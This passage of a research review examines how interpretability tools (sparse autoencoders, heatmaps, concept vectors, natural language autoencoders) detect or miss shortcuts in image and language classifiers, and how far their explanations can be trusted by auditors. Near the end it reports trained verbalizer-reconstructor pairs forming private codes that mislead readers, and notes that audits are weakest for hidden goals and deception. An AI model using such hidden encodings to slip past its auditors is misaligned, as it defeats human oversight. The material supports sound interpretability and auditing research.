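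A full stop at the end of a text is an inconspicuous signal, but the SAE still had a latent for it, presumably because punctuation is so common. Researchers may not have needed an SAE to find it, though. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary probe for AI writing over a large collection of other text, the probe also responded most strongly to punctuation.

Marks and colleagues also removed a shortcut from a classifier. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses using Pythia-70M's activations on short professional biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Before the removal, on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and the person's profession only 61.9% of the time.

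The researchers found a circuit of 67 latents that contributed to the classifier's answers. They read each latent's top-activating examples and the words it made more or less likely, then switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession, including some that promoted words associated with women. This required no extra labelled biographies.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
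|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Irrelevant latents switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Switched off, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession the classifier got wrong most often. For comparison, the researchers switched off 55 neurons chosen using the balanced data. The classifier's answers still matched gender 73.2% of the time, so the latents had isolated the shortcut much better than the neurons did.

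This is good evidence that shortcuts don't usually end up in the residual. The method switches off latents but not error nodes, so gender information in the error nodes could still have reached the classifier. But the classifier's answers matched gender only slightly more often than chance, so little of the shortcut can have depended on the error nodes alone.

The error nodes seemed to contain something relevant. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with SAEs specialised for a narrower kind of text. The new circuits included additional latents that accounted for part of what the general SAE had left in its error nodes, and accuracy on professions rose by 1.7%. The gain was small and could just as easily have come from better information about professions as from finding more of the shortcut.

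The result also holds beyond one small model. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested the same task on three language models with a faster way of finding circuits. Accuracy on professions was comparable to the original method's, and the match with gender stayed close to 50%.

But gender is an easy shortcut to find. Pronouns and other gendered words appear throughout a biography, so gender is the sort of common signal that an SAE should keep. Marks has since pointed out that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well. He takes this to mean that the task was easier than he had thought, and he is less confident that the method would work on a more complicated shortcut. He also doubts that the experiment shows SAEs are good at discovering shortcuts. He thinks it mainly shows that people who already know about a shortcut can remove it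 without labelled examples that separate it from the real task.

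## Backgrounds, textures and artefacts in image classifiers

Researchers have studied shortcuts most closely in image classifiers, where they can paste an object onto a new background or add a mark to a picture and see whether the classification changes. An audit can miss a shortcut because the summary omitted it, because the summary showed it and nobody noticed, or because nobody looked for it. Only the first case supports the claim that what summaries leave out tends to be shortcuts.

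### How far classifiers rely on background and texture

In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, mostly classified these pictures by texture, while people classified them by shape. In 2020, Xiao and colleagues found that ImageNet networks also use backgrounds and can classify many pictures from the background alone.

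Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the finding about texture. A picture with conflicting cues shows which cue determines the classification, but not how much the network relies on each. So they suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and measured how well people and networks still classified the images. Convolutional networks (CNNs) relied mainly on local shape, though newer designs and training methods reduced this reliance. The cues also differed by field, with classifiers of ordinary photographs relying most on shape, medical classifiers on colour, and classifiers of satellite and aerial images more on texture.

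In satellite images, texture may be the relevant feature, since a forest and a field look different from above largely because of their texture. A summary that leaves out texture may therefore lose a lot of what a satellite classifier uses, but little of what an ImageNet classifier uses. In skin images, colour can indicate an artefact such as ink or a calibration patch, but uneven colour is also a sign of melanoma.

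The evidence on backgrounds has held up better. In Waterbirds, a standard dataset of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, about 95% of the training pictures show a bird in its expected habitat. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan, 2024) reports that a network trained on it in the ordinary way had an average accuracy of 98.1%, but only 68.4% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

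An image classifier can rely almost entirely on the background when data is scarce and the background correlates strongly with the label. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a network on 800 pictures to classify a small red square as dark or bright. The brightness of the background matched the label in 98% of the pictures. On test data without this correlation, accuracy was 51.1% overall and 1.8% in the worst group.

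### What the highest-scoring pictures hide

O'Mahony and colleagues also tested whether top-activating examples reveal a shortcut. They trained a small network to tell white squares, ovals and hearts apart on a black background. In a chosen share of the training pictures, called the bias level, every square was on the left, every oval in the middle and every heart on the right. They placed the shapes in the other pictures at random, and a third of those pictures matched the pattern by chance. At a bias level of 0.4, position therefore matched shape in about 60% of the pictures.

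The researchers ranked pictures by the network's score for "square" and displayed the top six. All six showed large squares, and their positions did not reveal the bias. The researchers then displayed six random pictures with scores near zero. Three showed other shapes on the left, one showed a square on the left, and two showed squares elsewhere. Position had raised the scores of the other shapes and lowered the scores of the two squares that were not on the left.

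A large, clear square probably scores highly wherever it is, so position makes a visible difference only when the evidence from shape is weaker. In the earlier bird example, the ten strongest pictures all showed water, so a reader would have seen the cue. Here the top pictures didn't show the position cue, so the summary left out the shortcut.

Six pictures of each kind is a small sample. If a third of the shapes are on the left, four or more out of six will be there by chance about 10% of the time. But O'Mahony and colleagues saw the same pattern at a bias level of 0.9, where accuracy on unbiased test data was close to chance. At 0.4, the bias had improved accuracy on unbiased data, so the pictures show that position influenced the network, but not that this influence did any harm.

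The researchers then used mid-range pictures to repair classifiers, in one test a classifier trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. Blond men make up only about 1% of the training data, so a classifier can use gender as a shortcut. The researchers selected 3,839 of the 162,770 training pictures, all with scores near zero. They dropped 1,679 whose labels didn't match a vision-language model's output and grouped the rest into three clusters by their activations. The first cluster contained people with hair between brown and blond, the second contained pictures with poor lighting and other oddities, and the third contained blond people with short hair or other features associated with men. The researchers then retrained only the last layer, on balanced data drawn from the clusters.

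| Method | Group labels needed for training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 68.4% | 98.1% | 47.8% | 95.4% |
| Clustering all pictures (GEORGE) | No | 76.2% | 95.7% | 53.7% | 94.6% |
| Retraining on mid-range pictures | No | 87.8% | 97.3% | 85.5% | 90.9% |
| Retraining on data balanced by group labels | Yes | 90.2% | 97.0% | 80.7% | 85.4% |

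Mid-range pictures clearly contain useful counterexamples, partly because they include many of the network's mistakes. The 3,839 pictures from CelebA included 55% of its errors on the training data. The results are weaker evidence that an auditor could discover an unknown shortcut this way, because somebody had to look at pictures from each cluster and decide what they had in common, and gender was already a well-known shortcut in CelebA.

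Researchers still label the latents of image SAEs from the pictures that activate them most strongly. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026), a language model received captions for the parts of five top-activating pictures and proposed a label. To test the label, a language model used it to predict the latent's activations on five more top pictures and five random ones. This test has no mid-range examples unless a random picture happens to activate the latent moderately. The label also depends on the captions, so it can't include a background detail that is missing from them. Chiaburu and colleagues found that scores from this method did not correlate with other standard measures of interpretability, and that those measures did not correlate with one another.

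### Backgrounds that an explanation adds

An explanation of a network can also rely on a shortcut. To test whether a network represents a concept such as "fox", researchers often collect pictures of foxes and train a probe to detect foxes from the network's activations. The probe's weights form a *concept vector*. If most of the foxes are in fields, the vector may partly represent fields.

Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, looked for background bias in seven networks and more than 50 concepts. They cut objects out of test pictures, pasted them onto different backgrounds, and measured how well each concept vector located the object. Their score was the area where the predicted and true regions overlapped, divided by the total area the two covered. The table shows results for concept vectors made by averaging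 one vector per training picture. Each figure is the percentage change in the score on one kind of background, relative to a mixture of backgrounds.

| Concept | Fields | Indoors | Machinery | Roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red fox | +4.8 | −12.7 | −15.8 | −2.4 |
| African elephant | +5.4 | −11.7 | −17.2 | −2.8 |
| Wild boar | +4.6 | −8.3 | −11.1 | +0.1 |
| Siamese cat | +0.3 | +2.5 | −2.2 | −0.7 |
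| Street sign | +3.7 | −8.8 | −11.3 | −5.3 |
| Boathouse | +24.2 | −36.0 | −38.9 | −13.2 |

The paper warns that concept vectors might hide a failure to detect wild animals on roads. These results only slightly support that warning, since the scores for foxes and elephants fell by less than 3% on roads and the score for boars didn't fall at all. The differences between fields and indoor scenes were larger and are consistent with the vectors using the background as evidence. Machinery lowered the scores of most concepts, possibly because its busy texture makes any object harder to pick out.

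Schwalbe and colleagues next trained concept vectors on objects with randomised backgrounds. The new vectors pointed in substantially different directions from the earlier ones. They worked better on pasted backgrounds, with little or no loss in performance on the original pictures. One new background per training picture gave most of the benefit.

Some of the bias therefore came from the pictures chosen to define the concept, and the explanation had added a background cue that nobody had systematically looked for before. An auditor might then credit a network with recognising foxes when the vector was partly detecting fields. Any bias that remains after randomisation may come from the network itself, but Schwalbe and colleagues haven't tested whether the networks fail on the same combinations of object and background.

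### Cues that work by being absent

A classifier can also use the absence of something as evidence. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding that concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation:

$$f(x,\ C=1) < f(x,\ C=0)$$

Here $C$ is 1 when the concept is present in the picture $x$ and 0 otherwise. Such a neuron can result from a negative connection to a detector for the concept and a positive connection to something else. For example, a neuron for one breed of dog might respond to that breed's fur and be suppressed by the snout of a similar breed.

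Standard explanations tend to miss concepts that suppress a neuron. A heatmap of the pixels that contributed to an answer can only highlight what is in the picture, and the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly won't contain the concept that suppresses it. Many networks also set negative values to zero, so a neuron that a cue has suppressed looks the same as one that had nothing to respond to.

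To find out how common these neurons are, the researchers pasted a small patch into a corner of each of the 100 pictures that most strongly activated each neuron in a network's last main layer. The patch was either random or chosen to activate the neuron as little as possible. In VGG19, the average activation fell from 2.98 to 2.68 with random patches and to 0.94 with the least-activating ones. In a ResNet-50, it fell from 0.18 to 0.16 and 0.03 respectively. The effect was smaller in a vision transformer. Patches chosen for low activation can be expected to lower the activation, but a patch that was merely irrelevant to the neuron should lower it no more than a random one.

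A second experiment shows how this can hide a shortcut. Hesse and colleagues trained classifiers on skin images in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch next to it and no malignant lesion did. They first tried an existing correction, which penalises the network for using the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign, and then added a penalty for using it as evidence against malignancy.

| Training | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch added |
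|---|---|---|---|
| Biased data, no correction | 4% | 99% | 0% |
| Penalty for using the patch's presence | 66% | 88% | 17% |
| Penalties for using its presence and its absence | 74% | 88% | 43% |

After the standard correction, heatmaps for the benign answer showed little reliance on the patch. But adding a patch to malignant lesions cut accuracy from 88% to 17%, so the network still treated a missing patch as a sign of cancer. The heatmaps did not show this half of the shortcut, and an auditor relying on them would have approved the corrected network. Heatmaps for the malignant answer on benign pictures did show it, with the patch counting strongly against malignancy.

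Correcting both halves brought average accuracy on pictures without patches to 81%, the same as a network trained on unbiased data. Some of the bias seems to have survived, although Hesse and colleagues conclude that the correction removes it. A patch still cut accuracy on malignant lesions by about half (last column).

### Explanations that look acceptable

In the tests so far, the researchers knew about the cue from the start. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They planted artefacts in training data, confirmed that networks trained on it relied on them, and tried three kinds of explanation: highlighting important parts of the input, measuring how a network responds to a chosen concept, and ranking training pictures by their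 influence on an answer.

None of the three methods was effective when the user didn't know about the artefact in advance, and they did particularly badly on artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. The reason probably differs between methods. A heatmap can mark the background as important without showing that the blur is what matters, so the user can miss it. A test for a chosen concept would miss the blur because nobody would have thought to test for it. Heatmaps also gave false alarms, suggesting that the network relied on artefacts when it didn't.

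*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal shortcuts after all. Like the study by Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations of networks that use a shortcut with explanations of networks that don't. A consistent difference means the explanations carry information about the shortcut. But an auditor usually has no clean version of the network to compare with, and so may still miss the difference.

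Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023) give more direct evidence about the unexplained part in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's faces.) Even if an expert checks a network's explanations and approves them all, the network may still have a hidden shortcut that none of the explained images triggered. Their method weakens the parts of the network that played no role in the approved explanations, without anyone having to identify a shortcut. The pruned networks relied much less on hidden shortcuts and were more accurate on new data.

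This supports the claim that explanations can leave out shortcuts, but it doesn't show that most of the unexercised part consists of them. A legitimate feature that is important only for a rare disease might also be missing from the approved explanations, and pruning could remove it. The gain in accuracy depends on whether the shortcuts or the legitimate features matter more in the new data. The shortcut in Linhardt and colleagues' scenario also differs from a faint signal lost in compression, because it could be strong and easy to see in a picture that nobody checked.

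### Searching for spurious neurons

Reviewing neurons one by one is impractical in a large network. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets an auditor search neurons with words. For each neuron, the tool collects the pictures that activate it most and crops each one to the part that causes the activation. A second model, trained to place pictures and text in a shared space, turns each crop into a vector, and the neuron's description is the average of these vectors. An auditor can then type "watermark" and get the neurons with the most similar descriptions.

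In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, this search found neurons that respond to watermarks and other text printed over a picture. Earlier researchers had found such neurons more or less by chance. The shortcut was therefore well represented in the network and easy to find, at least for someone who thought to look for it.

The researchers also used a list of concepts they had made to label the neurons that matter for the class "ox". Some important neurons matched nothing on the list. When the researchers looked at the pictures for these neurons, they found neurons for Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which tend to accompany oxen in ImageNet. The labels left these shortcuts unexplained, as the claim predicts.

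But the result partly follows from how people write such lists. Someone describing an ox will think of horns and a wide muzzle, so the leftover neurons will tend to be about something else. The ox list still covered some spurious concepts, since carts and wheels received labels. The audits of skin-cancer and brain-scan classifiers by ICON decomposition also depend on a list, so their leftovers need the same caution.

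Dreyer and colleagues tested the network's behaviour on generated pictures that contained these cues but no ox. With a single cue, the network's score for "ox" separated these pictures from real ox pictures almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.98. With an Indian person, a palm tree and a cart in the same picture, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers more than half the time. An auditor testing one cue at a time could therefore easily dismiss cues that have a noticeable effect together.

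In a further audit of 26 ImageNet classes, the network used at least one spurious or background concept for every class, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". Relying on such a concept to some degree doesn't necessarily cause mistakes. Dreyer and colleagues' method may also understate backgrounds, because it uses only the strongest pictures and averages many crops, which reduces whatever varies between them. The researchers treat this as useful smoothing, but it would also weaken a spurious cue that appears in only a few crops.

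### Shortcuts that are strong and easy to find

Researchers have used ordinary explanations to find many shortcuts, including watermarks. Heatmaps showed them that one network recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture and that another recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

This fits the earlier prediction that summaries should catch most shortcuts. As O'Mahony and colleagues recount, Hermann and Lampinen found in 2020 that when several features predict the label, a network favours the one that was easiest to read from its activations before training. Training then strengthened features that helped with the task, as a shortcut does, and partly suppressed the others. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* adds, however, that networks sometimes adopt a shortcut that is no easier to learn than the relevant features, and that they tend to use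 shortcuts when the relevant features are noisier.

*Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) found that similar visual features tend to have similar complexity, and that important features also tend to group together. A summary that loses a region of related features might lose mostly simple features or mostly complex ones. Either loss could include shortcuts, because shortcuts can be simple, like a watermark, or complex, like gender.

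Delzer and Bender provide a fairer test than one based on shortcuts that heatmaps had already revealed, because they knew about each shortcut beforehand and strengthened or added most of them themselves. They used SpRAy, which computes a heatmap for every picture and groups similar heatmaps. Ideally, pictures that the network classifies by the shortcut fall into a separate cluster from those it classifies by the relevant feature.

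The experiments used nine versions of five datasets. In the "symmetric" versions, the cue matched the label in 98% of the pictures in each class. In the "asymmetric" versions, it matched the label in 98% of the pictures in one class and half of those in the other. Accuracy figures are for the worst group, before any correction.

| Task | Shortcut | Version | Worst-group accuracy | Usable SpRAy labels |
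|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Background brightness | Symmetric | 1.8% | Yes |
| Dark or bright square | Background brightness | Asymmetric | 12.0% | Yes |
| Smiling or not | Strength of a watermark | Both | 7.3% and 1.0% | In one version |
| Blond or not | Gender | Both | 38.2% and 40.6% | No |
| Healthy or cancerous tissue | Colour cast from the hospital | Symmetric | 9.2% | No |
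| Healthy or cancerous tissue | Colour cast from the hospital | Asymmetric | 42.1% | Yes |
| Stage of ovarian follicle | Size | Original data | 48.1% | Yes |

The results for the squares and the blond hair fit the view that strong shortcuts are easy to find. SpRAy detected the background brightness shortcut in the squares, which the network relied on almost completely. It missed the gender shortcut in the blond hair task, but the network relied on that one less. Gender is also more complex, since it involves hair, make-up and the shape of the face.

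The tissue images are an exception, because SpRAy failed on the version where the network relied heavily on the colour cast and succeeded on the one where it relied on it less. Delzer and Bender name severe imbalance as one of SpRAy's weaknesses. In the symmetric training data, only 8 of the 400 pictures in each class break the pattern, so a clustering method has little contrast between heatmaps to find. In the asymmetric data, one class has 200 pictures of each colour. A colour cast also covers the whole picture, including the cells a pathologist would look at, so a heatmap can highlight the right cells while the network is responding to their colour.

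Unknown shortcuts may be harder to find than even the successes suggest. For some datasets, Delzer and Bender got usable clusters only after trying many settings, and they doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut would have found those clusters.

Changing the picture can expose a shortcut that clustering heatmaps misses. The study also tested a method that alters each picture just enough to change the network's prediction, then has an expert judge whether the correct label has changed too. If the network now predicts "smiling" but only the watermark is different, the method adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label. This gave the best average accuracy across groups in six of the nine cases. On the asymmetric blond-hair data, where SpRAy had failed, it raised that average from 76.2% to 87.2%. But the expert was another network trained on unbiased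 data, which an auditor wouldn't normally have. The method also made no difference on the asymmetric tissue images, where SpRAy had found the colour cast.

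## What text descriptions of activations omit

The text of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) can contain any English phrase, so it could describe a shortcut that nobody thought to list. Whether it does depends on what the verbalizer learns to write about and how much of that the reconstructor needs to rebuild the activation.

### How an NLA learns what to write

The two halves of an NLA, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, start as copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives a prompt to describe an activation, with the rescaled activation in place of one of the prompt's tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It processes the verbalizer's finished description, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into a reconstruction of the original activation.

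A verbalizer that starts as a plain copy of the model writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore cut passages off at random points, had Claude Opus 4.5 write a short summary of each, and recorded the activation at the cut. They trained the verbalizer to write the summary from the activation and the reconstructor to predict the activation from the summary. After this warm start, the FVE was typically about 0.3 to 0.4.

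Reinforcement learning then improves the pair. The verbalizer gets a higher reward for a smaller squared error, while the reconstructor learns to fit the new descriptions. The FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and it reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished NLAs. Raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 for the open model Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

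Nothing in this reward favours readable text. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text even as the FVE rose. The researchers also penalise the verbalizer for straying too far from the way it wrote after the warm start. As Šekrst and Geld point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the warm start and this penalty keep the text in fluent English. They probably also keep its content close to what Claude chose to put in the summaries.

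Claude's choices followed a detailed prompt. The researchers asked for the four or five features most important for predicting the next words, in order of importance, with the last one describing the very end of the passage. They suggested looking at grammar, genre, style, the direction of an argument and repeated patterns. They also told Claude to focus on what a language model would be "thinking about", although Claude saw only the passage, not the activation. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

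Reinforcement learning can add a cue that Claude left out if mentioning it improves the reconstruction. Something like this seems to have happened with the early Claude model that replied in Russian to English prompts. In their prompt, the researchers also asked for some superficial features, namely style and repeated patterns, which are perhaps the closest thing in prose to texture.

The length limit also causes omissions. The NLAs have fewer than 500 tokens for each activation, and the released ones for open models stop at 150, according to *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026). The limit is there because a verbalizer with unlimited space could score well by copying out the passage. But a description with room for only four or five points has to leave out the rest, even a point that decides the model's answer.

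### Themes, names and details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the text for accuracy by running the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary passages. A smaller Claude model extracted every checkable claim the text made about the passage and judged whether the passage supported it. For a passage about Korean history, a claim about the theme might be that the passage concerns records of the Joseon dynasty, a claim about an entity that it names a certain king, and a claim about a detail that it contains a particular quotation.

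The researchers who ran the Carthage experiment report that 64% of this NLA's claims about themes were right, compared with 28% of its claims about entities and 24% of its claims about details. Most of the false claims were related to the passage. For example, the NLA named a particular chronicle of the Joseon dynasty when the passage was about Korean historical records but didn't mention that chronicle.

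Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims did more damage when they were related to the passage. Both differences were clear only on average, so the effect of deleting a single claim is weak evidence of whether that claim is true. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although one might expect it to fall if false claims contribute less to the reward.

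The text seems to carry its information through ordinary meaning. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. Rewriting the text to remove contradictions and make it coherent lowered the FVE substantially. Contradictory claims can't all be true, so some of the text that helps the reconstruction is probably false.

As training went on, the NLAs scored higher on tests of information that the activations could be expected to contain, though some gains were small. On one classification test, the Opus 4.6 NLA's score rose from 83% to 86%. This NLA had a lower FVE than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models but scored highest on four of the five tests, so FVE is a poor way to compare NLAs for different models.

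### Reversing one claim at a time

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, published in July 2026, Hiskias Dingeto measured how far a reconstruction depends on each specific claim in the text. The score, $\tilde{r}$, is the cosine similarity between the original activation and the reconstruction. Dingeto rescaled it so that 0 is the average score against an unrelated activation and 1 is a perfect match. A language model reversed one claim $c$ in the text $z$ and left the rest alone, which gave the altered text $z_{\neg c}$. The claim's grounding is the drop in the score:

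$$\Delta\tilde{r}(c) = \tilde{r}(z) - \tilde{r}(z_{\neg c})$$

A claim counts as grounded if the drop is larger than a threshold $\tau$.

Dingeto applied this to the released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B on web text. The NLA's descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but only 4.2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded with $\tau$ at 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. An edit that also rewrites the words around a claim makes the claim look more important than it is. With a less careful editing model, such edits inflated the apparent grounding about sevenfold.

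Changing the whole description shows what the score depends on instead:

| Change to the description | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Grammatical words (such as "the" and "of") masked | 0.72 |
| Synonyms substituted | 0.70 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 |

The reconstruction depends on the content words as a group, but on hardly any single claim. Dingeto concludes that the score reflects the gist of the passage.

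The figure of about 2% is a lower bound because the test misses many claims that do reflect the activation. In a control with a topic known to be in the activation, the reconstruction score identified that topic only 28% of the time. Repetition may be one reason. If a description mentions a rabbit in five places, reversing one mention leaves four for the reconstructor to use.

Low variance is another reason, as the earlier bird example shows. Suppose a description of the activation $(3, 0.3)$ correctly includes both the waterbird and the watery background, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation perfectly. Reversing the claim about the background gives $(3, -0.3)$. The cosine similarity between the two is $8.91/9.09$, or about 0.980, so the score drops by slightly less than 0.02. The claim is true and the reconstruction reflects it, yet it counts as ungrounded at all three thresholds.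 A much lower threshold wouldn't work, because edits that should have had no effect sometimes moved the score by as much as 0.017. An auditor therefore can't use the test to determine whether an NLA's claim about a low-variance signal is accurate or fabricated.

Dingeto also tried two ways of training the verbalizer to make grounded claims. Each improved the measure used in training, but the separate audit found no more grounded claims than before. The verbalizer had mostly learned to merge and repackage its sentences.

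### Details that the activation doesn't hold

Dingeto trained linear probes to recover facts about the passage from single activations, to find out how often details were missing because the activation didn't store them. After correction for guessing, the probes recovered about 6% of specific facts and about 18% of the gist. When Dingeto averaged the activations over many tokens, the probes recovered about 50% of the gist.

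Dingeto then took 316 false claims for which the correct answer was a single token, and looked for that answer in the model's activations with two methods. One was a probe, and the other applied the model's final step, which turns an activation into next-token predictions, to earlier layers. At the layer the NLA reads, the correct answer was among the top 50 candidates 4.7% of the time with the probe and 0.6% with the final step. Near the end of the model, these figures were 6.0% and 10.1%. Neither method recovered most of the missing details at any layer tested.

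When a text description of an activation omits a detail from the passage, such as a trademark, the activation itself may not contain that detail. A language model has little need to copy every detail into every activation, because later tokens can use attention to retrieve a detail from the token where it occurred. If a probe also fails to find the detail, it might still be in the activation in a form that neither the probe nor the model writing the description can read, but the probe's failure gives no reason to blame the description.

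The verbalizer introduces its own errors when it fills gaps with invented details. Dingeto studied this with small models trained on artificial stories, each with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The activation came from a point after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending, so it could not contain the last two. The NLA still confidently described all five.

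In these artificial settings, the text also failed to convey some information that the activation held (a readout gap). In a second set of stories, about a marketplace, a probe could read some facts from the activation 55–72% of the time, but the text stated them correctly only 15–26% of the time. When Dingeto trained the underlying model to keep chosen facts easy for a probe to read, new verbalizers described those facts correctly almost every time. So even when an activation contains a fact, whether the text conveys it depends a great deal on how clearly the model stores it.

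All five standard runs on the artificial stories also produced private codes, in which the verbalizer and reconstructor used wrong words as signals. In one story, Mia carries a compass through a forest, but the description put her in a market with a mirror. Reversing "market" or "mirror" made the reconstruction worse, yet a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbalizer got little from the wrong words. This kind of failure would mislead an auditor most, but the evidence that it occurs in the released NLAs is weak. Their scores hold up when the descriptions are paraphrased, which would not happen if they relied on a code tied to exact wording.

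### NLAs that started from false descriptions

If the reconstruction score rewarded truth, an NLA that began with false descriptions should learn to correct them. The Carthage experiment tested this with Qwen2.5-7B by having Claude replace its usual summaries with entirely false statements related to the passage, then training the NLA in the ordinary way. For a passage about a Latin American textile workshop, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites the result as evidence that reconstruction doesn't select for believable text.

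| Starting descriptions | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Accurate claims after warm start | Accurate claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's usual summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false ones | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with almost the same FVE, though one made about ten times as many accurate claims as the other. Reinforcement learning made the ordinary NLA less accurate. A language model judged the claims, and the ordinary NLA was trained on only 20,000 documents, so its accuracy may be unusually low. But the comparison between the two NLAs is what matters here, and both had the same judge and the same amount of training data.

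Even when told to make everything up, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly in its false descriptions. Earlier tests had found that removing the paragraph about the final token ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two paragraphs of a typical description made almost no difference. The researchers confirmed this by training another NLA on the last paragraph alone. It reached an FVE of 0.67 in fewer training steps.

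An auditor already knows the final token, because it is in the prompt. Most of the fraction of variance explained (FVE) may therefore come from information an audit can't use, and mentioning a cue in one of the description's other paragraphs would barely affect the FVE. The false claims might also have helped reconstruction, because they tended to share a theme with the passage and the reconstructor could have learned which falsehoods go with which subjects.

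### Identifying an activation and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem lies in the reconstruction test, because a description can score well by identifying an activation without saying what it does. They imagine a description that lists words that trigger the activation, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and also says that its purpose is to break bad news gently. The list alone may be enough to reconstruct the activation. The stated purpose could then be true, false or missing without affecting the score, yet it is the part an auditor cares about.

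An explanation of a model's activations can also be tested by intervention. In an earlier study, researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found features for Texas active before it answered "Austin". When they replaced those features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the swap would probably have failed. A reconstruction score doesn't test a prediction about behaviour in this way.

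Šekrst and Geld also interpret the deletion results differently. A false claim close to the subject helped the reconstruction more than a false claim far from it, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness to the right region of activation space. True claims about a passage would then help most because they are usually the closest. The researchers deleted only claims about the passage, so the results don't cover claims about the model's reasoning.

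Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had conceded before this argument appeared that the training objective doesn't require an accurate description. They recommend using NLAs to suggest hypotheses and other methods to test them. They also offer evidence that the text has some connection with what the model does. In one experiment, they edited a description to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, then reconstructed an activation from the original text and another from the edited text. Adding the difference between the two to the model's activation made the model choose odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal link, but reply that the edit would have the same effect whether it changed a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs.

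They also object to the advice to check an NLA's suggestions independently. Researchers can do this for ordinary behaviour, but the advice is least useful for hidden goals and deception, where independent checks are hardest to find. This objection has less force for shortcuts. An auditor who reads "ink" in a description can add ink to a clean picture and see whether the answer changes. For this test, the description only has to identify what the activation contains, including the ink. But a description can usually distinguish one activation from others without mentioning a faint cue.

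Denamganaï gives a short proof that no reconstruction score can guarantee readable truth. Let $V$ be the verbalizer, $R$ the reconstructor and $\sigma$ any consistent exchange of one text for another, such as swapping "water" and "land" throughout. If the verbalizer applies the swap and the reconstructor undoes it, then

$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V$$

and every reconstruction is unchanged. A person reading the text would now believe that each waterbird was on land. The proof shows what a score can't rule out, and leaves open how often trained NLAs end up like this.

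To measure how useful real NLA text is, Denamganaï used about 95 chat conversations for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A language model wrote a short, true account of each conversation and up to eight altered versions, each with one or two claims changed. A second language model then had to pick the true account using only the NLA's text. On a scale where 0% means the text helped no more than text from a different conversation and 100% means every choice was correct, the second model scored 12% for Qwen and about 26% for Gemma. It scored close to 100% when it could read the conversation itself.

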